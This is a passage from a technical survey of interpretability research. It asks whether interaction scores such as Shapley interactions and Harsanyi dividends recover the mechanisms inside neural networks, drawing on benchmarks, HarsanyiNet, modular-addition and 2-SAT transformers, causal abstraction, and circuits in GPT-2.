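The test's reference values may be wrong here. For max(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, the term equals 2, but the joint effect of the pair is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1, since either input alone already raises the output. For the product x₁x₂, the joint effect is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, the same as the term. If Janizek and colleagues used the value of each term as its true interaction, a correct interaction score would look wrong on maximums.

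In another test, they planted 20 pairwise interactions among ten inputs, replaced the top-ranked interactions in the training labels with noise, and retrained the network to see how fast its error grew. They report in the main text that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method, but according to their appendix, the Shapley interaction index did equally well.

Since all the planted groups are pairs, the Shapley interaction, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices would give them the same scores, so these tests can't help choose between them. They do show that the scores depend on training. When Janizek and colleagues gave a network random weights or trained it on shuffled labels, the correlation between its interactions and the original ones fell to zero.

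*Shapley Sets* (2023) tests its method on a formula built from terms that combine several inputs, such as X₁/(2 + X₄) and sin(2X₅ + X₆). The method gives one score to each set of inputs that the formula can't separate. It recovered every set with zero error, while ordinary Shapley values had errors because they split each set's value among its members. The correct answers were given only as totals for sets, so scores for single inputs could hardly have matched them.

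### A 2026 benchmark, and two kinds of logic with one score

When an interaction score for a trained model disagrees with the formula that generated its training data, the index may be wrong, or the model may not have learned the formula. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, distinguishes these cases by scoring each formula directly and then scoring models fitted to noisy samples from it. The formulas have eight inputs and include products, an exclusive-or, a three-way product and a rule that changes with a third input.

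On the formulas themselves, n-Shapley values up to pairs (Oh calls them k-SII) ranked the planted pairs first every time. On small neural networks, 95% of their top-ranked pairs were planted, compared with 86% for Oh's method, which uses fewer contexts. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure that gives each pair one score for a whole dataset, was perfect on the formulas but fell to 15% on the neural networks. Oh did not test Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap.

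Finding the right pair still leaves open how its members interact. Suppose each of two inputs is "high" half the time, and we mask an input by averaging over the data. Oh compares these cases:

| Case | Neither visible | x₁ visible | x₂ visible | Both visible | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| AND, x₁ high and x₂ low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

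In the OR, x₂ makes x₁ unnecessary, while in the AND it switches x₁ off. A rule that used only the pair score and x₁'s own score labelled none of these cases correctly on the fitted models. x₂'s own score distinguishes them, since it is +0.25 in the OR and −0.25 in the AND. Adding the sign of this score to the rule raised its accuracy over all types of case from about 50% to between 91% and 94%. Pair scores therefore need to be interpreted together with the single scores.

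Oh calls these types of logic "mechanisms", but the labels depend only on outputs, so this benchmark also tests the recovery of a function.

### HarsanyiNet, a network made of AND steps

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, planted a mechanism. Their network, which comes from Zhang's group, consists of blocks of hidden units. Each unit has a set of children, which are inputs in the first block and units from earlier blocks after that. The unit takes a weighted sum of its children's activations, sets the result to zero if any child is zero, and then replaces negative values with zero:

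z = ReLU((Σ a_c z_c) · Π 1[z_c ≠ 0]),

where c runs over the children, a_c is a weight, and 1[z_c ≠ 0] is 1 if child c is active and 0 otherwise.

Each input enters as its value minus its baseline, so a masked input enters as zero. This switches off every unit that depends on that input, directly or through a chain of children. The inputs a unit depends on form its receptive field R. The unit is active only if all of R is visible, and inputs outside R don't affect it. Across all masked versions of the input, the unit therefore behaves as a constant times the AND of R, with at most one non-zero dividend.

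The network's output is a weighted sum of all its units. By linearity,

I(S) = Σ w_u z_u, summed over the units u whose receptive field is S.

Dividing each term by the size of its receptive field and summing over the units whose receptive field contains i gives the Shapley value, φ(i) = Σ w_u z_u/|R_u|. A HarsanyiNet for "not bad" could be the adding network from the first section, with one unit for "not" (activation 1, weight −1), one for "bad" (activation 2, weight −1), and one for both words (activation 4, weight 1).

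Training determines which children each unit has by setting on/off switches. These switches have no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues use them to compute the output but use a smooth substitute when updating the switches.

The HarsanyiNet paper compares its network with two versions of ShapNet, an earlier network that also produces Shapley values in a single run. Shallow ShapNet computes them exactly but allows interactions among only a few inputs. Deep ShapNet allows larger interactions but does not guarantee exact values.

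| Dataset | HarsanyiNet accuracy | Shallow ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet's Shapley error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% | 0.409 |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% | 0.412 |
| Yeast | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% | 0.127 |
| TV news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% | 0.239 |

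The Shapley values HarsanyiNet computes had an error of at most 0.00000012 on every dataset, which is rounding error. On the census data, two fast approximations applied to the same network had errors of 0.70 (DeepSHAP) and 0.27 (FastSHAP). To get the true values, Chen and colleagues ran the same HarsanyiNet on every masked version of the input, using 12 chosen parts for the images. The result therefore confirms that the formula and the code are right, but it doesn't test whether dividends can uncover an unknown mechanism.

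The accuracy figures show that a network made of AND steps can recognise digits almost perfectly and do respectably on photographs, so the gate network described earlier is a practical design. Whether ordinary training produces such a network remains untested by these figures. The sparsity is partly built into the design. The version for tables has three blocks of 100 units, so on the census data at most 300 of the 4,096 possible groups can have a non-zero dividend.

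Even in HarsanyiNet, the scores leave out part of the computation:

- Units with the same receptive field share one dividend. If one contributes 3 and another −3, the dividend is zero although both are active. In the large image version, 512 neurons at each location share a receptive field.
- A unit for three words could have the children {a, b} and {c}, or {a} and {b, c}. The dividend of the triple can be the same either way, so it doesn't reveal how the network assembled the group.
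- The match requires the baseline the network was built with. A different masking value would enter as something other than zero and would no longer switch the units off.

### Transformers compiled from programs

A fairer test would plant a mechanism that wasn't designed around dividends, and tools for doing this exist. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Lindner and colleagues (2023) presented a compiler in *Tracr* that turns a RASP program into a working transformer. They argued that researchers could use compiled models to check whether other interpretability tools give correct explanations, according to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024).

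Most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, unlike those in trained ones. To make more realistic models, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 transformers in *InterpBench* to follow known circuits, 85 of which come from compiled programs. During training, they replace a component's activations on one input with its activations from another. The output must change exactly as it would if they made the same swap in the program. They also swap activations in components that the program doesn't use, and penalise any change in the output. Without this penalty, a network could pass the first check while computing part of its output in those components. The 16 main models passed both checks on 100% of the validation data.

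Gupta and colleagues then used these models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC beat Subnetwork Probing when both were applied to whole components (p ≈ 0.0004), a comparison that earlier work had left unclear. This tests whether the methods recover a mechanism, but they look for internal components and don't score groups of inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also describes RASP programs as a benchmark for faithfulness in mechanistic interpretability.

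No published test seems to compare interaction scores for inputs with the program a transformer was compiled from. Such a test would take little compute, since ten input words need only 1,024 runs of a tiny model. We can partly predict the outcome. Suppose the program computes the fraction of words equal to "x" and then checks whether it exceeds one half. If the input is three words, all "x", and masking replaces a word with something else, this is the majority game. The dividends are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, although no step of the program checks for a pair or a triple.

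We can't predict how often the scores would match the program's steps across a large and varied collection of models. People and GPT-4 wrote the programs in InterpBench, and a network trained in the ordinary way may solve the same tasks differently, so even a high match rate might not carry over to such networks.

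## Small networks taken apart, and axioms for internal steps

Researchers have read the weights and changed the activations of a few small trained networks, and worked out how these networks solve their tasks. We can therefore compare interaction scores with a computation the network learned in training rather than one that someone planted. This work has also led to a different kind of axiom, which refers to a network's internal steps, so the same-v argument doesn't apply to it.

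### Four axioms about internal steps

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) divides a network into consecutive steps, such as layers, and compares it with an interpretation, a short readable program divided into the same number of steps. The network's activations are lists of numbers, while the program works on symbols, so the analyst also has to supply two maps for each step. The abstraction map α turns activations into symbols, and the concretization map γ turns symbols back into activations. Both ideas come from abstract interpretation, a computer science method for analysing a program through a simplified version of it.

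Let aᵢ be the network's activations after step i, and let hᵢ be step i of the interpretation. Let sᵢ be the symbols the interpretation produces by running its first i steps on the input.

| Axiom | What must hold at every step i |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | Overwriting aᵢ with γᵢ(sᵢ) leaves the network's output unchanged |
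| Component replaceability | Overwriting aᵢ with γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁))) leaves the network's output unchanged |

Each condition must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues count the failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε, so even a perfect match gets a small positive ε.

Under the component axioms, each step of the interpretation starts from the network's actual state before that step, so errors that build up across steps go undetected. Suppose each step is wrong on 1% of inputs. Every component equivalence check passes with ε = 0.01, but after ten steps the interpretation may disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs. After 100 steps, the component checks no longer guarantee any agreement. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a bound of this kind only by assuming, among other things, that every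 step of the network is invertible. They therefore also require the prefix checks. They regard the four axioms as necessary for a valid interpretation, but not always sufficient.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present an older approach, causal abstraction, as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network's state has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Gupta and colleagues used the same swaps to train the InterpBench models. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

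This test can tell apart the adding and flipping networks for "not bad", which no interaction index can do. Suppose both networks also handle "good". The flipping network gives it a sentiment of 2. The adding network adds 2 for "good" and subtracts 4 if "not" is also present, so both networks output −3 for "not good". The test runs each network on "not bad" but overwrites the unit for the sentiment word with its value from "good". The flipping network reverses the 2, subtracts 1 and outputs −3, as its algorithm predicts. The adding network still adds the 4 for "not" with "bad", so it outputs −1 + 2 + 4 = 5.

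Causal scrubbing also swaps activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a test by resampling that should preserve behaviour. Suppose we hypothesise that a unit records only whether a sentence contains "not". If the hypothesis is right, we should be able to replace the unit's activation on one sentence containing "not" with its activation on any other such sentence without changing the output.

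Palumbo and colleagues object that both tests, as people use them, judge the internal steps by their effect on the output. They borrow an example in which a network stores 1/x where the interpretation has x, and a later step undoes the inversion. Every swap then produces the predicted output. Prefix equivalence fails if α has to be linear, because no linear map turns 1/x into x for more than two values of x. If α can be any function, it can invert 1/x, and the four axioms accept the interpretation too. The example shows that the verdict can depend on which maps we allow, though how much it matters is debatable, since x and 1/x carry the same information.

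### A transformer that adds on a circle

The best-known network that researchers have taken apart adds two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder after dividing 150 by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this network, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right. This delayed improvement is the "grokking" in the title.

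According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. It works in three stages:

1. For each number a, it looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention layer and the hidden neurons combine the two numbers, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
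3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) at each of the five frequencies and adds them up. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle to identify the right answer, but the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

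Some of the evidence for this account is observational. A weighted sum of the five cosines, the form the account predicts, accounts for 95% of the variation in the output. The interventions are stronger evidence. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the network's error (its cross-entropy loss) by only 3%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of a + b, the loss fell by half. Removing only those ten directions raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.7). Deleting any of the five frequencies from the final output seriously hurt performance, while deleting all the others improved it. This test changes only the output, so it is weaker evidence about the steps that lead to it.

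Palumbo and colleagues point out that these tests resemble the component axioms and that nobody had run the prefix checks, so they ran all four checks. The interpretation matched the network on all of the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set, with ε = 0.000335. But for the second stage, they counted two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on what came later. When they instead compared the values after rounding to one decimal place, ε was 1. The network therefore only approximates the sines and cosines of a + b, but closely enough to produce the right answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence axioms reveal less about the internal values under the looser comparison.

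### Three scores for one sum

With two input numbers, a and b, there are four masked states (neither visible, only a, only b, and both) and so three non-empty interactions. The value function v is the output for the correct answer, and masking a number means averaging over all 113 of its possible values. In the idealised algorithm, a cosine averaged over a full circle is zero, so v is 5 when both numbers are visible and zero otherwise. The dividends are therefore 0 for a, 0 for b and 5 for the pair.

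That is a perfect sparse explanation, with one AND interaction that reproduces every masked output. But it shows only that the network needs both numbers. A table of stored outputs for all 12,769 pairs would get the same three scores. The explanation is the same for all 12,769 sums, and the scores don't reveal the circles, the five frequencies or the trigonometric identities.

Looking at outputs across many inputs can reveal more than looking at one input at a time. Nanda and colleagues took a Fourier transform of the outputs over all values of a and b and found only 20 large components, all at the five key frequencies. SPEX couldn't find these frequencies because its Fourier transform runs over masks, not over the values of a and b.

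A computation inside a network can also look complicated when it is described in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier work had found that such networks use nearly all the ordinary frequencies, which suggested a messy algorithm. But every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 17. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, and its algorithm turns out to be addition on a circle again.

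### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argue that small changes in design lead networks to add in different ways. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. The first had normal attention, and they concluded that it used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which they call the Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention to weight all positions equally, so it could add the two numbers' vectors but not multiply their entries together, a step the Clock requires.

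They call this second network's method the Pizza. It averages the two points on the circle to get their midpoint. The direction of this midpoint is half the angle for a + b, up to a half turn. The network then has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Ordinary neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = r(x) + r(−x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. The method is weak when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

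For a single circle, the outputs are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The value functions therefore differ, and an interaction index can detect the difference. With masking by averaging as before, the Clock always gives each number alone a dividend of 0 and the pair a dividend of 1. In the Pizza, each number alone gets about 0.21 cos(w(a − b)), and the pair gets the rest.

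| Position of a and b on the circle | Clock: a, b, pair | Pizza: a, b, pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same point | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| A quarter turn apart | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71 |
| Opposite | 0, 0, 1 | −0.21, −0.21, 0.42 |

One input may not be enough to tell the two networks apart, since scores of 0, 0 and 0.71 could also come from a Clock with smaller outputs. Over many inputs, a pair score that changes with the distance between a and b would suggest a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues use a similar clue, also from outputs alone. They measure how much the outputs for correct answers vary at a fixed distance, relative to how much they vary overall. This ratio was 0.85 for their Clock network and 0.17 for their Pizza network. They also found evidence inside the Pizza network. When they kept only one circle of its input vectors, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs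 and the Clock formula about 75%.

But the clue helps only someone who already has both algorithms in mind, because nobody could work out from the scores in the table that one network averages two points and doubles an angle.

Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the right answer is where the sets overlap. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

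In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the hidden neurons of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one frequency at a time. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, where the inputs formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza. The Clock would give only the rim of a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

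If they are right, two networks can have visibly different outputs and still share an algorithm. A difference in interaction scores would then be no better evidence of different mechanisms than a match is of the same mechanism. The dispute also shows that an interpretation can satisfy the four internal axioms at one level of detail without settling what happens at the next level down. Palumbo and colleagues treated everything from the attention layer to the input of the hidden neurons as one step, and the disagreement is about what happens inside that step.

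### A transformer that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer and analysed it. Its task, 2-SAT, seems better suited to a symbolic reading than arithmetic is. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", over five true-or-false variables. The network has to determine whether some assignment of truth values makes all ten clauses true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

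The first layer works as a parser. In each clause, its attention gathers information about both terms at the position of the second term. Only 34 of the second layer's 512 hidden neurons matter for the answer. Each responds mainly to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. For example, one neuron is active when the formula holds with x₀ true and the other four variables false. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, few enough for the network to check them all. If any of the 34 neurons is strongly active, the network outputs "satisfiable".

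The interpretation has two versions. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula holds under at least one of a few listed assignments. The detailed version uses small decision trees, which can also require that the formula fails under some assignment. The table gives the error rates ε, in percent.

| Check | Parser | Neurons, simple | Neurons, detailed | Answer, simple | Answer, detailed |
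|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Component replaceability | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The parser's 0.004% means no mismatch in 80,000 test formulas, counting "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. The 18.2% for the neurons is high because a formula counts as a failure if the interpretation gets any of the 34 neurons wrong. If the errors were independent, each neuron would be wrong on only about 0.6% of formulas.

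The simple version predicts the network's answers better than the detailed one, with an error of 0.3% against 1.3%, but it predicts the neurons much worse. Anyone comparing the two only by their outputs would choose the version less faithful to the computation.

The prefix checks also detected a deliberate error, as intended. Palumbo and colleagues corrupted the parser's interpretation by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. This changed the results of the prefix checks but not those of the component checks on the later steps, and the error in the final answer rose from 1.3% to about 3.2%. That is well below the 9.6% of formulas with a corrupted clause, because a wrong clause often doesn't change whether a formula is satisfiable.

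These results largely support a symbolic reading of the network. The parser recovers the clauses exactly, and the neurons come close to testing assignments. The final "or" is less convincing. The interpretation counts a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues had to set the activation to 2 to make the network behave as predicted. Without this amplification, 13.5% of the network's answers changed under the simple version and 24.9% under the detailed one. The network seems to add up moderate activations from several neurons, whereas under the interpretation, one is enough. The network was also trained on a logic problem, so finding logic in it is weak evidence about networks trained on photographs or text.

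The symbols in this network are not interactions between parts of the input, either. Consider these four clauses:

- x₀ or x₁
- x₀ or not x₁
- not x₀ or x₁
- not x₀ or not x₁

No assignment satisfies all four clauses, but any three can hold together. Suppose these four are the only source of contradiction in a ten-clause formula, masking replaces a clause with one that is always true, and a perfect network outputs 1 for "satisfiable" and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero interaction is then a four-way AND with a score of −1. This is a correct and useful fact about the formula, but no neuron described above detects that group of clauses. Each neuron tests one or more assignments against the whole formula. A textbook method that follows chains of implications from clause to clause would get the same score.

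For a satisfiable formula, the scores are even less informative. Removing clauses can't make the formula unsatisfiable, so v is 1 for every set of visible clauses. Every interaction is therefore zero, even though the network has parsed ten clauses and tested the assignments.

### Many explanations for one network

Even with access to a network's internal steps, there can be more than one valid explanation of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The researchers searched for every circuit that still computes this function when the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be labelled with logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their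 activations.

They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are 56 ways to build exclusive-or from AND, OR and NOT within the depth they allowed, all with the same dividends of 1, 1 and −2. They tested two of them and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

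The task is probably part of the problem. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, even with some noise added to the inputs. Modular addition has 12,769 combinations, and the 2-SAT test set had 80,000 formulas. But richer inputs may not be enough. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They suggest that for some purposes this doesn't matter, because an explanation that lets us predict and control a network can be useful even if it isn't the only one.

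Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about the maps between activations and symbols. They show that if the maps can be any invertible functions, causal abstraction in the form researchers usually test lets any algorithm for a task fit any network that solves it. The theorem has further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
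- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to be matched with its layers in the right order.

The adding network shows how this can happen. Its first unit holds −1 if "not" is present, its second holds the sentiment of the other word, and its third holds the correction for the combination. On "not bad" they hold −1, −2 and 4. The network failed the swap test for the flipping algorithm because swapping the sentiment left the old correction in place. Suppose we choose a map that subtracts twice the product of the first two numbers from the third. On "not bad" the product is 2, so the mapped values are −1, −2 and 0. If we replace the −2 with the 2 from "good" and apply the map in reverse, the units become −1, 2 and −4, and the output is −3, as the flipping algorithm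 predicts. The adding network now passes as a flipping network, but the multiplication that lets it pass is in the map.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable maps exist, and they might be impossible to learn from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps and tested them on new examples. One task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On another task, which compares pairs of vectors, flexible maps reached more than 80% on an untrained network. But accuracy for one candidate algorithm stayed near 50% even on a trained network, apparently because the maps weren't flexible enough.

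Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem. The map in the adding example multiplies two activations, so this restriction would exclude it. Palumbo and colleagues used linear maps for modular addition, and for 2-SAT they used simple maps that pick the closest match or apply a threshold. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store information this way. They know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A partial safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the network had been fully trained, which suggests they were detecting something it had learned.

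## What the insides of language models show about symbolic interactions

The network that adds numbers and the one that checks logical formulas don't compute with interactions between parts of their input, but both are tiny, and each does a single artificial task. Zhang, Ren and Lou make their claim about language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers have found several kinds of symbolic structure in models of that size, but it is less clear whether any of them is the kind the claim requires.

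### What would count as internal support

Suppose a masking experiment gives the pair "never" and "fails" a strong AND interaction. Internal support for this interaction would be a signal, such as a neuron's activation, that is large only when both words are visible. Removing that signal should also remove the pair's score and leave most other scores unchanged. Without this removal test, the signal might be a by-product that the network never uses.

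No published study seems to have done this for a list of word interactions extracted from a language model. The evidence in favour is less direct. Some researchers have found logic gates that join a model's components, and others have found representations built from symbols.

### Logic gates between components

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have studied the circuit behind this behaviour more than almost any other. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues, who are not the group behind HarsanyiNet, sort the connections in such circuits into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all the components that feed it, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

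They tell the gates apart with two interventions. Both use the original text and a corrupted version, in which "Alice" replaces the second "John". In noising, the model processes the original text, but the researchers overwrite one connection with its value from the corrupted text. Denoising is the reverse, with one original value inserted while the model processes the corrupted text. For a gate with two senders, each worth 1, the effects are these:

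| Gate | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender | Noising effect minus denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 falls to 0 | stays at 0 | 1 |
| OR | stays at 1 | 0 rises to 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2 falls to 1 | 0 rises to 1 | 0 |

The last column gives the pair's discrete derivative, treating the two senders as the players. So the gate test is an interaction score, applied to components instead of words.

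Chen and colleagues ran one circuit search with noising and another with denoising. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output changed. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one changed it little. For ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one.

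The number of gates of each type depends on the search method. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and keeps those above a threshold, finds nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER gates. A method that estimates effects from gradients finds far fewer OR connections. A third method, which learns which connections to keep, finds few AND or OR connections and many ADDER ones, because it scores each connection by its individual effect, while the connections in an AND gate have a shared effect. We therefore can't say what fraction of GPT-2's circuit consists of AND gates. The gates' effects on the output are more consistent across methods, with ADDER gates contributing clearly more than AND or OR gates.

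The labels are also imprecise. If the noising search returns many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections end up labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the two searches the same size. Every connection that either search finds must also get one of the three labels. In the multiplying network from the table of axioms, (1 + x₁)(1 + 2x₂), noising lowers the output from 6 to 3 or 2, and denoising raises it from 1 to 2 or 3. Both searches would find both connections, so the gate would be labelled an ADDER, although the pair has a joint effect of 2.

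The gates' connections are more persuasive. In the circuit for the "Mary" sentence, AND gates mostly join components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, needs signals from a head that detects repeated words and one that attends to the previous word. OR gates mostly join components with the same function, which act as backups for each other. An earlier study of the circuit identified these functions, so the method that assigned the gate labels did not produce this pattern.

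A search that uses only noising misses some of these backups, and which ones it misses is partly random. For circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs of the third method differed by about 90 more connections with noising alone than with both interventions. Yet the circuits found with both interventions reproduce the model's output no better. A missing backup doesn't show up in a test of outputs while the main component still works.

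Even if GPT-2 does contain many AND and OR gates, its outputs wouldn't necessarily have a short list of word interactions. We can compute the parity of two inputs by subtracting (a AND b) from (a OR b), which takes three gates. Nine copies in a chain, 27 gates in total, compute the parity of ten inputs, which has 1,023 non-zero dividends. A short list of interactions doesn't imply that a network contains such gates either, since the network that squares sums has a single AND dividend and no AND gate.

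Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, come closest to computing interactions and studying a circuit on the same model. They measured interactions among ten attention heads in GPT-2's circuit for the same task, covering every combination of heads. They record a pair's most extreme joint effects across contexts rather than the average. Synergy is the largest positive effect, and redundancy is the size of the largest negative one. In the three-input majority game, where the Shapley interaction index gives each pair zero, this method would give each pair a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1. They report that it separates redundant backup heads from heads that work together, much as the OR and AND labels do. But the players are heads, not words, so the study doesn't test whether a list of word interactions matches the circuit.

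(Their argument against ordinary interaction scores needs a correction. For the parity of three inputs, they state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair zero. That is true if the list goes up to triples. If it stops at pairs, the triple's dividend of ±1/2 has to go somewhere, and the pairs get ±1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and ±1/4 under Faith-Shap.)

### Symbols bound to roles

The best internal evidence for symbols of any kind comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They start from a puzzle about word order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same to it. A tensor product representation avoids this by binding each symbol, called a filler, to a role such as "subject" or "second in the list". To bind them, we multiply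 every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The representation of the whole is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where ⊗ is that product, the sum runs over the filler-role pairs, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, the letters are numbers (A = 1, C = 3) and the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then "CA" is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and "AC" is (1, 3). Without roles, both would be 4.

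Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether an ordinary network represents its input this way. The researchers choose a set of roles and fit the formula to the network's vectors. Then they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the output is still right.

The method can fail, so its successes are informative. On small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, roles that counted positions from both ends gave entirely correct outputs at least 97% of the time on average, for every task and architecture. Giving every letter the same role failed on all these tasks and worked only for sorting the letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

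McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, but only on the vector for the full stop after a sentence or list. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words from that vector, then gave it the formula's version of the vector. The decoder reconstructed simple sentences perfectly. As they point out, this doesn't show that the language models use the structure, because they tested only the decoder's behaviour.

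McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b perform six tasks with the substituted vectors: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence. They replaced the vectors for the input in every layer and left only those for the fixed instructions unchanged. With roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

They also edited single symbols. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective such as "polite" from the object of a sentence to the subject worked 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. They could usually replace a word by changing only its own vectors, but to move a word they had to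 change the vectors of other words too, so the model spreads information about structure across the sentence.

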